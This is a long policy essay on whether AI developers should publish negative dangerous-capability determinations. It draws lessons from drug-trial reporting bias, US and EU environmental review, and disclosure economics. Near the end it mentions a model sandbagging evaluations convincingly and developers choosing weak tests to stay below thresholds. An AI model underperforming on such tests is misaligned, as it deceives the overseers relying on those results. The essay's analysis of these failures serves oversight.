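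A duty to disclose that covered only negative determinations and the evidence supporting them would require a developer to publish only its favorable results, which is roughly what the antidepressant makers did voluntarily. The developer could leave out an alarming test. Suppose Model M is above the threshold, and its developer has five independent tests, each with a 30% chance of making such a model look harmless. The chance that all five make it look harmless is only about 0.2%, but the chance that at least one does is 83%. In that case, a developer free to choose which test to report could support its determination without making a false statement.

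The reversal also affects the quality of the tests. A drug company has good reason to run a careful efficacy trial, because a sloppy one tends to miss a real effect and the drug then fails. In a search for harm, sloppiness helps the company, because a trial with too few patients will probably find no side effects. Weak elicitation likewise makes a finding of no dangerous ability more likely. The drug rules on registration don't make companies run stronger trials. For both reasons, drug safety data are a closer comparison for tests of dangerous abilities than efficacy trials are, except where a developer can advertise the ability, as with finding security flaws.

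### Vioxx

In 1999, Merck began selling rofecoxib as Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis and other conditions. Its selling point was that it would be easier on the stomach than older drugs such as naproxen. Merck tested this in VIGOR, a trial with more than 8,000 patients, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000. Patients on Vioxx had fewer serious stomach problems but more heart attacks. The article's figures were based on 17 heart attacks in the Vioxx group and four in the naproxen group. Its explanation was that naproxen might protect the heart, in which case Vioxx was harmless.

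Five years later, the journal's editors published an "expression of concern". Three more patients on Vioxx had had heart attacks during the trial, bringing the total to 20, and at least two of the article's authors had known this well before publication. The authors answered that the three heart attacks came after a cut-off date in the analysis plan, so leaving them out was correct. The editors pointed out that the trial had stopped counting heart problems a month earlier than stomach problems, and that the article hadn't mentioned this. An earlier cut-off for the harm than for the benefit would make the drug look better, even if the plan had specified both.

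Merck's choice of analysis also mattered in two other trials of Vioxx, in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease or Cognitive Impairment* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) used internal documents disclosed in lawsuits. In April 2001, a company analysis that counted every patient found 34 deaths among those on Vioxx and 12 among those on a placebo. In July, Merck sent the FDA an analysis that counted deaths only during treatment or shortly after it, which gave 29 and 17. The first analysis shows nearly three times as many deaths with the drug as with the placebo, and the second shows fewer than twice as many. Merck disputed the criticism and maintained that it had acted responsibly.

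Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004 after another trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. In 2007, the company agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits.

The parallel with AI testing is close in one respect. Merck's drug looked safer than it was mainly because of the choice of a date, a definition and a favorable explanation, without anyone having to hide a whole trial. An AI developer can make similar choices about which prompts to use, when to stop testing and whether to treat a surprising score as a fluke.

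The case is also a warning about relying on a regulator. Merck had told the FDA about the three extra heart attacks before the article appeared, and the agency posted the information on its website early in 2001, but the drug stayed on sale for more than three years after that. Because Merck had filed the data, outsiders could later compare it with the article, but the filing didn't make anyone act on the difference at the time.

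### What companies said about rejected drugs

When the FDA turns down a drug, it sends the company a complete response letter listing the reasons. For decades, the agency kept these letters secret unless it later approved the drug. Investors and doctors had to rely on whatever the company chose to announce.

Lurie, Chahal and colleagues could read the letters because they worked at the FDA. In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs and associated public announcements from sponsors* (2015), they compared 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases. In 11 cases the company announced nothing, and in another 13 the announcement matched none of the reasons in the letter. The announcements conveyed 93 (14%) of the letters' 687 statements about what was wrong. Seven letters reported more deaths among patients who took the drug, and only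 one of those companies mentioned it.

In a system card, as in these press releases, a company summarizes evidence that its readers can't see. The results show how little a truthful-sounding summary can contain when nobody can check it. They don't prove that AI developers leave out as much, because a drug company announcing a rejection is trying to limit the damage, whereas a developer announcing a negative determination has good news.

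The FDA began releasing its complete response letters in bulk in July 2025. Eglovitch's *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* (2025) reports that the first 200 or so concerned drugs the agency later approved, and that most were already public. In September the FDA added 89 letters about drugs it hadn't approved, and promised to publish new ones promptly, with trade secrets and personal information removed. Debevoise's *FDA's Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters ("CRLs")* (2026) warned companies that investors and prosecutors could now check company statements against the FDA's own reasons.

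A law firm soon petitioned the FDA over the policy on behalf of an unnamed drug company, arguing that companies needed a larger role in the process and that the agency had to remove all confidential information. The petition listed letters in which the agency had failed to do so. The FDA suspended the releases in April 2026, then posted 14 more letters in July (Fierce Biotech, 2026). By November, it appeared to have paused again, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026).

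Part of the problem is legal. The FDA has long treated even the existence of an application as confidential, and it used to say it would need a new regulation to release the letters. It then released them without one, which left the legal basis unclear, according to CSPI (2026), a consumer group that Lurie went on to lead. The FDA has since proposed a rule that would end the presumption of confidentiality. An AI regulator that might want to publish the determinations it receives would do well to have that power from the start, because companies that have filed documents in confidence will resist a later change.

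### Lessons for AI developers' tests

Turner and colleagues could measure publication bias only because they knew how many trials there had been. No outsider knows how many tests of dangerous abilities developers have started. A system card lists the tests that the developer reports, and may leave out those it started and abandoned. A count of all tests started, with a note of what happened to each, would be the most valuable thing to borrow from drug regulation, because it would cover the tests whose results a developer would want to hide.

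Registration before testing would also be harder to secure for AI models than for drugs. A drug trial needs hospitals, an ethics committee and hundreds of patients, so a company can hardly run one in secret first. Model M's developer could try the 200 questions privately, see a score of 71%, and then register a different test. Much of AI testing is also exploratory, and a register that included every experiment would be useless to readers. Any rule would have to distinguish exploratory tests from those used to make a decision, and whoever enforced it would need access to the developer's test logs to check that the company had complied.

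Fixing outcomes in advance is easier to apply to AI testing. The equivalent of a primary outcome is the score that would count against the model, along with the prompts, the number of attempts and the rule for stopping. OpenAI already sets indicative thresholds before testing, so recording them outside the company would take little extra work. VIGOR shows that a plan can be slanted too, so the plan deserves as much scrutiny as the result. Testers often discover flaws in a test while running it, so they should be free to change it as long as they declare the change and also report the original score.

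All the main discoveries about these drug trials came from comparing a company's public account with a fuller file that somebody else held. The FDA's files were used for the antidepressants and the rejected drugs, and documents from the lawsuits were used for the Alzheimer's trials. Only some of the new AI laws create such a file. The EU's AI Office receives full model reports from developers that follow the Code of Practice, so in a few years someone with access could repeat the study by Lurie and colleagues for system cards. California receives only summaries about models in internal use and exempts them from its public records law, so a researcher there could not do what Turner and colleagues did when they used the federal equivalent of that law to obtain the reviews of the eight older antidepressants.

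A penalty of more than $10,000 a day has not made sponsors report on time, probably because they know that the FDA doesn't impose it. Public notices seem to have worked when the agency sent them. DeVito and colleagues could name every late sponsor without the government's help, because the register gives each trial's completion date and the law sets a reporting deadline based on that date. No comparable register or deadline exists for AI models. If a developer had to make an entry for each threshold by the day of release, anyone could see which entries were missing, such as Astra's loss-of-control rating.

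## What environmental review shows about findings of no significant impact

Environmental law offers a closer parallel to negative determinations than drug trials do, because US agencies have spent decades publishing decisions that a project needs no full environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of a project before they build, fund or permit it. An agency can avoid the most demanding kind of study, which can take years, by deciding that the effects won't be significant, and in many cases it has to explain that decision in public.

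### Three routes through the review

Suppose a company wants to run a power line across federal land. The agency in charge of the land first checks whether the line fits a categorical exclusion, a type of project that the agency has decided normally has no significant effects. The Bureau of Land Management has exclusions for projects such as snow fences and nesting platforms for wild birds, according to GAO's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014), a report by Congress's auditors. If the line fits one, the agency must also check for extraordinary circumstances, such as a rare species on the site, and the review ends if it finds none.

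If no exclusion fits and the agency doesn't know whether the effects would be significant, it writes an environmental assessment. This shorter study leads either to a finding of no significant impact, which gives the agency's reasons and ends the review, or to a full environmental impact statement. An agency that expects significant effects goes straight to the full statement.

The statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *42 U.S.C. § 4336*, requires the assessment to be a "concise public document" that sets out the basis for the finding. Unless an exclusion applies, an agency must write one even if the significance of the effects is "unknown". But the agency may use any reliable data, and it need not do new research unless the research is essential to choosing between alternatives and the cost and delay are reasonable. Under a similar rule, Model M's developer would have to explain why a score of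 52% puts the model below the biological-weapons threshold, but it could often decline to run another test.

### The Starship finding

SpaceX needed a license from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to launch Starship, a 400-foot rocket, from Boca Chica on the Texas coast. The FAA prepared an environmental assessment of the launch program as a whole. On June 13, 2022, it issued a mitigated finding of no significant impact, meaning it expected no significant effects if certain measures to reduce harm were in place. The FAA explains in a later assessment for the same site that finishing the environmental review doesn't guarantee a license, because SpaceX must also meet requirements on safety, risk and financial responsibility.

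The first full test came in April 2023. The rocket exploded shortly after takeoff and debris fell on nearby animal habitats, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Houston Press reports that the accident burned about four acres of state park and scattered pieces of the concrete launchpad across six miles. The following month, environmental groups and the Carrizo/Comecrudo Tribe of Texas sued the FAA, arguing that the agency should have prepared a full impact statement.

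In September 2025 a federal judge ruled for the FAA. According to ELR's case summary, *Center for Biological Diversity v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2025), the judge found that the assessment's conclusions were well reasoned and that its weaker parts, which "left something to be desired", still fell "within a broad zone of reasonableness".

The judge had to decide whether the FAA had reached its finding reasonably, which it could have done even if the launch went badly. The ruling therefore doesn't mean that the agency predicted the effects correctly. The accident doesn't prove the finding wrong either, since four burned acres may not count as a significant effect in law. California's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith could similarly protect a mistaken negative determination about an AI model.

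Because the FAA had published its reasons, the groups could challenge them specifically and the judge had a record to examine. But the ruling came more than three years after the finding and did not stop the launch. By then the FAA had also published another assessment, in April 2025, which builds on the 2022 assessment. If a court had struck down the first assessment, the agency would have had to reconsider the second.

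### How many projects take each route

The best official count comes from the stimulus program that followed the 2008 financial crisis, because Congress ordered regular reports on the program's environmental reviews. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, published *The Tenth Report on the National Environmental Policy Act Status and Progress* (2011), which covers more than 191,450 reviews that agencies had finished by June 30, 2011. Agencies used exclusions for more than 183,650 of these reviews, made more than 6,950 findings of no significant impact, and completed full statements for about 830 projects or activities.

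The table lists these figures alongside three narrower counts. GAO collected the counts for the Department of Energy and the Forest Service. The last row comes from *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026), an analysis for the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group that supports building clean energy.

| Reviews counted | Number | Exclusions | Assessments | Full statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
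| Stimulus projects, to June 2011 | 191,450 | 95.9% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Department of Energy, 2008–2012 | 9,060 | 95% | 2.6% | 2.4%, with supplements |
| Forest Service, 2008–2012 | 14,574 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Energy projects, mostly 2000–2025 | About 32,000 | 91% | 9% together with full statements | |

The stimulus count is old, and it may not represent ordinary government work, because Congress wanted the money spent quickly and agencies favored projects that were ready to start. One review could also cover many projects, and one project could need several reviews. The count includes only assessments that ended in a finding of no significant impact, so it doesn't show how often an assessment led an agency to prepare a full statement instead. Agencies don't routinely track the number of exclusions or assessments, according to GAO, and some don't record their most routine exclusions.

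Agencies therefore make at least nine out of ten decisions by the route that leaves the least public evidence. Most of these decisions are probably correct, since much of the agencies' work is as harmless as repainting a building. But Zapatka and Landau point out that you can't tell from the number of exclusions whether each project qualified, and they want every agency to publish its exclusion decisions so that researchers can compare them.

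Documenting exclusions looks feasible, because the Department of Energy already documents all but its routine ones, and officials there told GAO that an exclusion usually takes a day or two. At least one agency's rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), provides for a record of these decisions called a "Finding of Applicability and No Extraordinary Circumstance". A rule for AI exclusion decisions could likewise exempt trivial changes to a model and require a short note on the others.

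### How an agency creates an exclusion

Agencies give more public evidence when they create a categorical exclusion than each time they use it. In the guidance *Establishing, Revising, Adopting, and Applying Categorical Exclusions Under the National Environmental Policy Act*, the council's chairman, Scarlett (2026), advises an agency creating an exclusion to write a record showing that projects of this type normally have no significant effects, consult the council, and announce the exclusion and where to find the record. Agencies now have more than 2,000 exclusions between them. They can adopt one another's and don't have to notify the public each time they use an adopted one.

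Scarlett interprets "normally" as "considerably more often than not". An exclusion can therefore cover a category in which some projects do serious damage, and the check for extraordinary circumstances has to catch them. This standard may be tolerable for snow fences, but it would be far too weak for biological weapons, because a rule that correctly cleared nine models in ten could still allow the release of a very dangerous one.

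Agencies can use a series of past findings of no significant impact to justify a new exclusion. Scarlett suggests looking at what happened after those projects went ahead, where data exist, but doesn't require agencies to collect any. If nobody checked whether the earlier predictions were right, an agency could base a standing exclusion on a repeated mistake. An AI company runs the same risk when it exempts a model because an earlier one passed.

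### Changes to the law since 2023

In 2023, Congress amended NEPA to put categorical exclusions into the statute, let agencies borrow them from one another, and set deadlines of one year for an assessment and two for a full statement. It also limited assessments to 75 pages and full statements to 150, or 300 for an unusually complex project. Zapatka and Landau found that 83% of energy-related assessments completed since then met their page limit, while 35% of full statements exceeded 300 pages.

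According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *CEQ NEPA Rulemaking*, President Trump then ordered the council, on his first day back in office, to propose withdrawing the central regulations, and it withdrew them through an interim rule in February 2025 and a final rule in January 2026. Each agency's own procedures are now the main framework, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Many of those procedures were decades old and inconsistent with the 2023 amendments, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*.

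The requirement to make assessments public survived because Congress had written it into the statute. A duty for AI developers would probably also last longer in a statute than in an agency rule, because an agency can withdraw its own rule much more easily than Congress or a state legislature can repeal a law.

The Supreme Court weakened judicial review in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided 8–0 on May 29, 2025. A lower court had overturned the approval of a Utah railway partly because the federal board hadn't studied the effects of separate upstream and downstream projects. The justices held that the lower court should have deferred to the board and that NEPA didn't require it to study those effects, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025)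 quotes the opinion's description of NEPA as a "procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* says that even if a court finds a review inadequate, it doesn't always have to cancel the approval while the agency does more work.

The judge in the Starship case took the phrase "a broad zone of reasonableness" from this opinion. Opponents of a project can still read the reasons for a finding and sue over them, but they are less likely to win than they were in 2022. People can also still use a published finding to spot mistakes and criticize the agency.

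### Findings that depend on promises

The Starship finding is one of many in which the agency accepts that a project could do significant damage but relies on mitigation, meaning measures that keep the damage below the threshold of significance. A highway department might promise to build a tunnel for animals, replant a wetland or stop work in the nesting season, and the finding is correct only if the department keeps its promise and the measures work.

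*New CEQ Guidance on NEPA & Mitigation* (2011), a post on the law blog Legal Planet, criticized agencies for frequently using mitigation plans to avoid a full environmental impact statement and not always carrying them out. Even when agencies did carry them out, they might not check whether the measures had worked, or might not publish the results. The Council on Environmental Quality responded to these problems in 2011 with guidance that asked agencies to set measurable standards and monitor the outcome.

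Caltrans, California's transportation department, reviewed whether local road projects had kept their environmental promises. Every project with final plans available included the promised measures against harm during construction, and every finished project had the promised measures that an inspector could still see. But the reviewers had trouble finding evidence that builders had kept the promises due before construction, and staff said they rarely received monitoring reports. These results suggest that agencies usually build what they promise but often don't learn whether it works. The review covered only local road projects in California, and there seems to be no comparable national count.

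Monitoring would probably be the weak point for AI too. Suppose Model M could help make a weapon, but its developer adds a filter that blocks the dangerous answers. Outsiders can easily see that the filter exists, but will have a much harder time learning how often determined users get past it, or whether the developer loosened it six months later because customers complained.

Environmental law also misleadingly gives mitigated and ordinary findings the same title, "finding of no significant impact", although a project with a mitigated finding might do serious damage without the promised measures. AI developers should distinguish the two cases. If Model M is safe only because of its filter, the developer should report that the model is above the threshold and that its safeguards are adequate, so that readers know the conclusion depends on the filter working.

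### Staying below the line

Critics object that agencies and companies shape their projects, or just the paperwork, to avoid a full statement. The usual reply is that changing projects is one of the law's benefits. If a company reroutes a road around a wetland to get a finding of no significant impact, the wetland survives, even though the company did it to save time. Transportation and Forest Service officials told GAO that the reviews lead to better-designed projects, but GAO found little evidence of the benefits beyond such testimony.

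The reply covers changes to the project, but not changes that affect only its description. An agency can define the affected area narrowly or apply an exclusion that doesn't quite fit. Zapatka and Landau warn that agencies risk lawsuits and unexpected damage when they use exclusions mainly to save time. Their data can't show how common this is, because the files record which route an agency took, not the quality of its analysis. They found that larger solar projects tended to get more demanding reviews, which is some evidence that agencies choose the route based on a project's likely effects.

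Published exclusion decisions would allow a sharper test. Suppose an agency excludes power lines of up to 20 miles. If researchers found many lines of 19 miles and hardly any of 21, that would be good evidence that companies were designing lines to stay under the limit. Researchers would still need to visit the sites to learn whether the shorter lines had done less harm.

An AI developer has the same two options. It could remove papers on dangerous viruses from Model M's training data, which might make the model less useful to an attacker, or replace a rigorous test with a weak one, which would lower the score but leave the model as dangerous as before. Either could put Model M below the threshold, and a reader who sees only the verdict can't tell which the developer did.

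### Cost, delay and lawsuits

Agencies have a strong financial reason to prefer a finding of no significant impact. GAO reports that from 2003 to 2012, the Department of Energy paid contractors a median of $1.4 million for a full statement and $65,000 for an assessment. These amounts exclude the department's own staff time. Few other agencies track costs, and the only government-wide estimates, from 2003, are $250,000 to $2 million for a typical full statement and $5,000 to $200,000 for an assessment.

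The difference in time is also large. The 197 full statements that agencies finished in 2012 took an average of 4.6 years. In their data on low-carbon energy and power projects, Zapatka and Landau found medians of two years and nine months for a full statement and ten months for an assessment. Neither comparison shows what an agency would save by preparing an assessment instead of a full statement for a given project, because bigger and more controversial projects tend to get full statements. GAO also lists causes of delay unrelated to NEPA, such as lack of money, engineering problems and local opposition.

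Lawsuits are rare compared with the number of reviews. Opponents filed 94 cases under NEPA in 2011, down from an average of 129 a year between 2001 and 2008, and the government won most of those that courts decided. A single case can still delay many projects, and agencies may write longer documents than readers need because they expect to defend them in court. But no agency can enforce NEPA against the others, which some people say is why opponents sue.

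Most of the money and time in environmental review goes into studying a project, and an AI developer that has tested its model has already done the corresponding work. These figures therefore don't show that publishing reasons must be ruinously expensive.

### Europe's duty to give reasons

EU environmental law has a rule specifically for decisions not to carry out a full assessment. The law sorts projects into two lists. Projects on the first list, which the EU considers inherently risky, always need an assessment. National authorities decide whether projects on the second list need one, a step called screening. They can examine projects individually, set general thresholds, or do both.

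Article 4 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), as amended, sets out the screening procedure:

1. The developer gives the authority information about the project and its likely significant effects. It can also describe measures to avoid or prevent them.
2. The authority compares the project with published criteria and decides within 90 days, except in unusual cases.
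3. The authority publishes its decision with the main reasons. If no assessment is necessary, it must also publish any protective measures that the developer proposed.

The duty to give reasons now applies equally whether or not a project is found to need an environmental assessment. In 2004 a company applied to build a secure hospital on a former naval base in Nidderdale, a protected landscape in northern England. A court canceled the first planning permission because, among other faults, the local council hadn't screened the project. The council then decided that no assessment was necessary, but reversed this decision after a resident, Christopher Mellor, sent it more information and it took further advice. In December 2006 the national government overruled the council, writing that the project was unlikely to have significant effects because of "factors such as its nature, size or location".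 Mellor went to court to get a proper explanation.

English rules at the time required an authority to give full reasons if it decided that an assessment was necessary, but none if it decided that one wasn't. AI companies' frameworks often have a similar imbalance, since finding that a model crosses a threshold can trigger reports and reviews that finding it below the threshold doesn't.

In *Mellor v Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government* (2009, case C-75/08), the European Court of Justice held that an authority didn't have to put its reasons in the decision itself, but had to give them, or the relevant documents, to any interested party who asked. Otherwise people couldn't decide whether a legal challenge was worth making. The EU later amended the directive to require the main reasons in every published screening decision.

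Giving reasons only on request worked for Mellor because he already knew about the hospital. Outsiders often don't know that an AI company has made an exclusion decision, so they wouldn't know to ask. Even under the amended EU rule, countries may set thresholds below which a project needs neither an assessment nor a screening decision, so the authority publishes no reasons for those projects.

#### Splitting a project

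Numerical thresholds give developers a reason to divide a project into pieces. The English rules in Mellor's case applied to urban development of more than 0.5 hectares outside sensitive areas. A builder with 1.2 hectares could have applied separately for three plots of 0.4 hectares, each small enough to escape screening. EU judges have ruled that developers can't avoid an assessment this way and that authorities must consider the combined effects. American agencies may use several exclusions for one project, but Scarlett advises them to record a single decision about the project as a whole.

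A series of small model updates can have the same result without anyone planning it. Suppose Model M scores 52% on the 200 laboratory questions and each update adds two percentage points. A developer that compares each version only with its predecessor may never see a significant change, even though the fourth update would reach 60%, the score at which the developer needs further tests. Anthropic's policy guards against this by requiring the company to compare each new model with those it has already analyzed.

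### How well the comparison holds

Each of the American routes has a rough counterpart among decisions about AI models.

| Environmental review | AI counterpart | What the public can read | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | Exclusion decision | The category and the evidence for it, but often not each use | Agencies exempt types of project in advance, while AI companies usually compare a new model with an old one |
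| Finding of no significant impact | Negative determination | The assessment and the reasons | Agencies predict effects on a place, while AI companies infer an ability from tests |
| Full impact statement, then approval | Acceptable with safeguards | The full study | NEPA lets an agency approve a harmful project after studying it, while AI frameworks generally call for safeguards |

A mitigated finding falls between the last two rows. Its conclusion reads like a negative determination, but the reasoning depends on safeguards.

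The biggest difference is that an AI developer makes the decision about its own product. In environmental review, a public agency usually decides, even if the company that wants the permit supplies the analysis or pays a contractor to write it. A government owes its citizens reasons in a way that a private company doesn't, so NEPA is a weak legal precedent for making companies publish their reasons. But a company has more to gain from a favorable answer than most officials do, which gives outsiders a stronger reason to want the evidence. US nuclear and food rules are closer to AI in this respect because they leave some decisions of this kind to companies.

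Environmental review and AI disclosure also differ in who can go to court. The judges in Mellor's case required reasons largely so that he could decide whether to sue. If Model M's developer published a poor argument, most readers would have no comparable case to bring, and under California's AI law only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty. Published reasons would still help the attorney general, researchers and customers, but they would achieve less than in environmental law unless somebody had the power to require a better assessment.

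Environmental review also concerns a known place. Mellor and his neighbors knew their valley well enough to tell the council something that changed its mind, and anyone could see the burned land and broken concrete at Boca Chica. Model M has no local residents who could notice a mistake, and the people best able to find one are biologists and professional evaluators, who may live anywhere and need access to the model or its test results. A description of a wetland is also usually safe to publish, unlike Model M's answers about pathogens.

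## Arguments for and against a duty to disclose

The case for requiring developers to disclose their negative determinations, along with the evidence, rests on five premises:

1. A negative determination removes safeguards, so an error can do grave harm.
2. Errors are likely enough to matter, and they tend to favor the developer.
3. Outsiders who see the evidence would catch errors or deter developers from making them.
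4. No cheaper measure would do as well.
5. The costs of disclosure are tolerable.

People dispute all five, and some of them hold much better for one threshold than for another.

### The harm an error could do

A mistake about biological weapons could contribute to a catastrophe. If wrongly clearing Model M raised the chance of a $13.8 trillion loss, like that from Covid-19, by one in 100,000, the expected loss would rise by $138 million, far more than it would cost to write up the determination. This shows that even a very unlikely attack can be worth worrying about. But the same calculation can justify almost any precaution, including a ban on the model, so it doesn't show that disclosure is the right one.

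The case for disclosure is weaker when a determination changes little. Anthropic kept biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5.2 even though it had placed the underlying model below its higher biological threshold. Under Anthropic's current policy, if the company wrongly placed a model below its threshold for automated AI research, the public would mainly lose some planned protections and a published argument. The case is stronger when a developer leaves out safeguards because of the determination, and strongest when it also publishes the model's weights.

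### How likely errors are

Nobody has measured how often developers wrongly place a model below a threshold, and developers have sometimes been cautious even when this meant extra work or delay. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes two examples. Anthropic decided that the worrying behavior of Claude Opus 4 didn't amount to a major new risk, but still added protections against jailbreaks and the theft of its weights. Google announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its early warning threshold for cyberattacks, and sped up its work on safeguards before the model reached the critical level. OpenAI later treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level, and it paused some work on Astra for a similar reason.

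These decisions are good evidence that developers don't always interpret doubt in their own favor. They are weaker evidence about cases where a developer announced that its model was below a threshold, because the public hears about caution more easily than about its absence. In the same document, OpenAI was also less cautious about GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy than about its hacking ability. Holden Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic suggests that the temptation to interpret doubt favorably exists even at a company that tries to resist it.

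A low error rate could still produce errors regularly. If developers made 20 independent determinations a year, each with a 3% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 46%. The 3% figure is a guess, and most errors would do no harm because nobody would exploit them. But the premise is only that errors are likely enough to be worth looking for, and the evidence supports this.

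Newman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that private companies "must not be the only ones deciding what is 'safe enough'", since the risks fall on everyone. This argument doesn't depend on the error rate. They welcome Google's openness about Gemini but find it "chilling" that Google alone chose how to set the threshold and how to judge whether the model had crossed it. This is a reason for outsiders to help set thresholds, which a duty to disclose would not achieve by itself.

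### Whether readers would catch mistakes

Outsiders have found problems in companies' determinations by working from what the companies published. The Midas Project noticed the missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, and outside reviewers questioned how few experts had rated Claude Mythos 5.1.

A developer could respond to a legal duty with boilerplate, such as "After a holistic assessment of all available evidence, we conclude that Model M does not reach the threshold." Reporting is often vague even without lawyers' involvement. McCaslin and colleagues find that model reports frequently omit basic details of method, and note that companies tend to write them on aggressive commercial schedules. Under their reporting standard, developers would state which results would have counted for or against the capability, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether staff disagreed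 about them. Developers would find it hard to provide such specific information with boilerplate, so the objection applies more to a loosely worded duty than to disclosure itself.

The pool of people who can review such evidence is also small and overlaps with the companies under review, as Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) concede in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. The Carnegie report on SB 53 by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues shows how closely connected the field is. Since contributing to it, one author has joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another author now works for the California office that receives developers' confidential summaries. These moves don't count against the report, but they show how hard it would be to staff an independent review.

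Even a few readers can be useful, because one good review can inform everyone else. If ten readers each had an independent 10% chance of spotting a flaw, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of them would spot it. But they would all be reading the same evidence, so if Model M had sandbagged convincingly, even a thousand readers might miss it.

Disclosure works worst against fraud. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. Publishing the results would not have exposed the cheating, because the results were false. A long, technical report can also make a bad determination look solid, so disclosure might lead the public to trust Model M more than it should. Readers will probably catch weak tests and bad arguments fairly often, but they will need help from auditors, whistleblowers or independent testers to catch deception by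 the model or its developer.

### Why companies might disclose without a law

The simplest alternative to a legal duty is to let companies decide whether to disclose. According to a well-known economic theory, this should be enough to get them to do so. *Quality Disclosure and Certification: Theory and Practice*, a survey of the research, calls this theory the "unraveling result" and traces it to papers that Grossman and Milgrom published separately in 1981.

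Suppose five developers each know the chance that their own model is dangerous, and these chances are 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. If all five stay silent, customers assume the average, about 15%. The three developers with the safest models therefore publish their evidence. Customers then assume 30% for the other two, so the developer at 20% publishes as well. Only the developer at 40% stays silent, and customers can infer its model's risk from that silence, so a law requiring disclosure would add only paperwork.

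This works only if customers know that every developer has evidence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explained why a company might withhold information even if releasing it wouldn't help a competitor. One reason is that outsiders may not be able to tell whether the company has any information to release.

Suppose 1,000 developers each have a model like Model M, and 200 of these models are dangerous. Half the developers have tested their models well enough to know whether they are dangerous. Of these, 400 learn that their models are harmless and publish this, while 100 learn that their models are dangerous and stay silent. The 500 that didn't test are also silent. Of the 600 silent developers, 200 have a dangerous model, so an outsider would put the chance at 33%. A developer that knows its model is dangerous benefits from that estimate because it understates the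 danger. If 90% of developers had tested, an outsider would put the chance at 71%, and a dangerous model would be harder to hide.

Frontier AI is closer to Dye's case than to the unraveling result. OpenAI's missing loss-of-control rating for GPT-6 Astra is an example. An exclusion decision also leaves outsiders unsure whether the developer is withholding test results or has none to publish.

The theory also assumes that a company loses something by staying silent. Buyers of a drug care about its side effects because they will suffer them. But a business that uses Model M to write software has little reason to pay more for proof that the model can't help a terrorist, since any victims would mostly be other people. Governments and insurers might care more, but they aren't usually the main customers.

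Even people with a direct interest often misread silence. In experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, one player could reveal information to another or withhold it. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the uninformed players weren't suspicious enough when told nothing, unless they got repeated feedback. One example from the survey is restaurants, which usually haven't displayed their hygiene reports until a law required it.

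Companies that disclose can choose what to show. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) points out that AI suppliers can advertise good benchmark scores while saying less about limitations and safety risks. Companies can also choose the test. *Test Design*, an economic analysis of sellers who choose how to certify their products, concludes that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate, and that a planner acting for society could improve outcomes by raising the standard. A developer that chooses an undemanding test for Model M and announces a pass would fit this pattern.

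Voluntary disclosure is therefore unlikely to produce the evidence that outsiders need. Anthropic's Risk Reports show that it can be detailed, but Anthropic can change its policy at any time.

### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A company that must publish whatever it learns may prefer not to learn it. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) concluded that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose".

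Suppose there is a 20% chance that Model M is dangerous, and a perfect test costs $5 million. Model M would earn $100 million if everyone knew it was harmless and nothing if everyone knew it was dangerous. Its income falls in proportion to the chance of danger that outsiders perceive, so a perceived chance of 20% would bring in $80 million. The table shows the developer's expected income after paying for any test.

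| Rule | If the developer doesn't test | If it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is optional, and outsiders assume that a silent developer's model is average | $80 million | $91 million |
| Disclosure is optional, and outsiders assume that silence means danger | $0 | $75 million |
| The developer must disclose any test result | $80 million | $75 million |
| The developer must test and disclose | Not allowed | $75 million |

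When disclosure is optional, the developer does better by testing, whatever outsiders assume about silence. In the first row, for instance, a developer that tests has an 80% chance of a good result, which it discloses to earn $100 million. If the result is bad, it says nothing and still earns $80 million. The average is $96 million, or $91 million after paying for the test. As more developers test, outsiders grow more suspicious of silence and the figures move toward the second row, where testing has a larger advantage over not testing.

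When disclosure is compulsory, outsiders know that a silent developer hasn't tested, so they assume the average 20% chance that its model is dangerous. The developer can then earn $80 million without testing. Testing would also earn it $80 million on average, from an 80% chance of $100 million and a 20% chance of nothing, but it would have to pay for the test. It therefore doesn't test, and nobody learns whether Model M is dangerous. A duty to test solves this problem at a cost of $5 million.

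Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found a weaker version of the same effect. In their model, companies still have some reason to test when disclosure is compulsory, because knowing the risk helps them set a better price, but they have less reason than when they can hide bad results. Either rule could be better for society, depending on whether it gains more from the extra tests or from seeing the bad results. If the government could perfectly control how much companies tested, compulsory disclosure would clearly be better.

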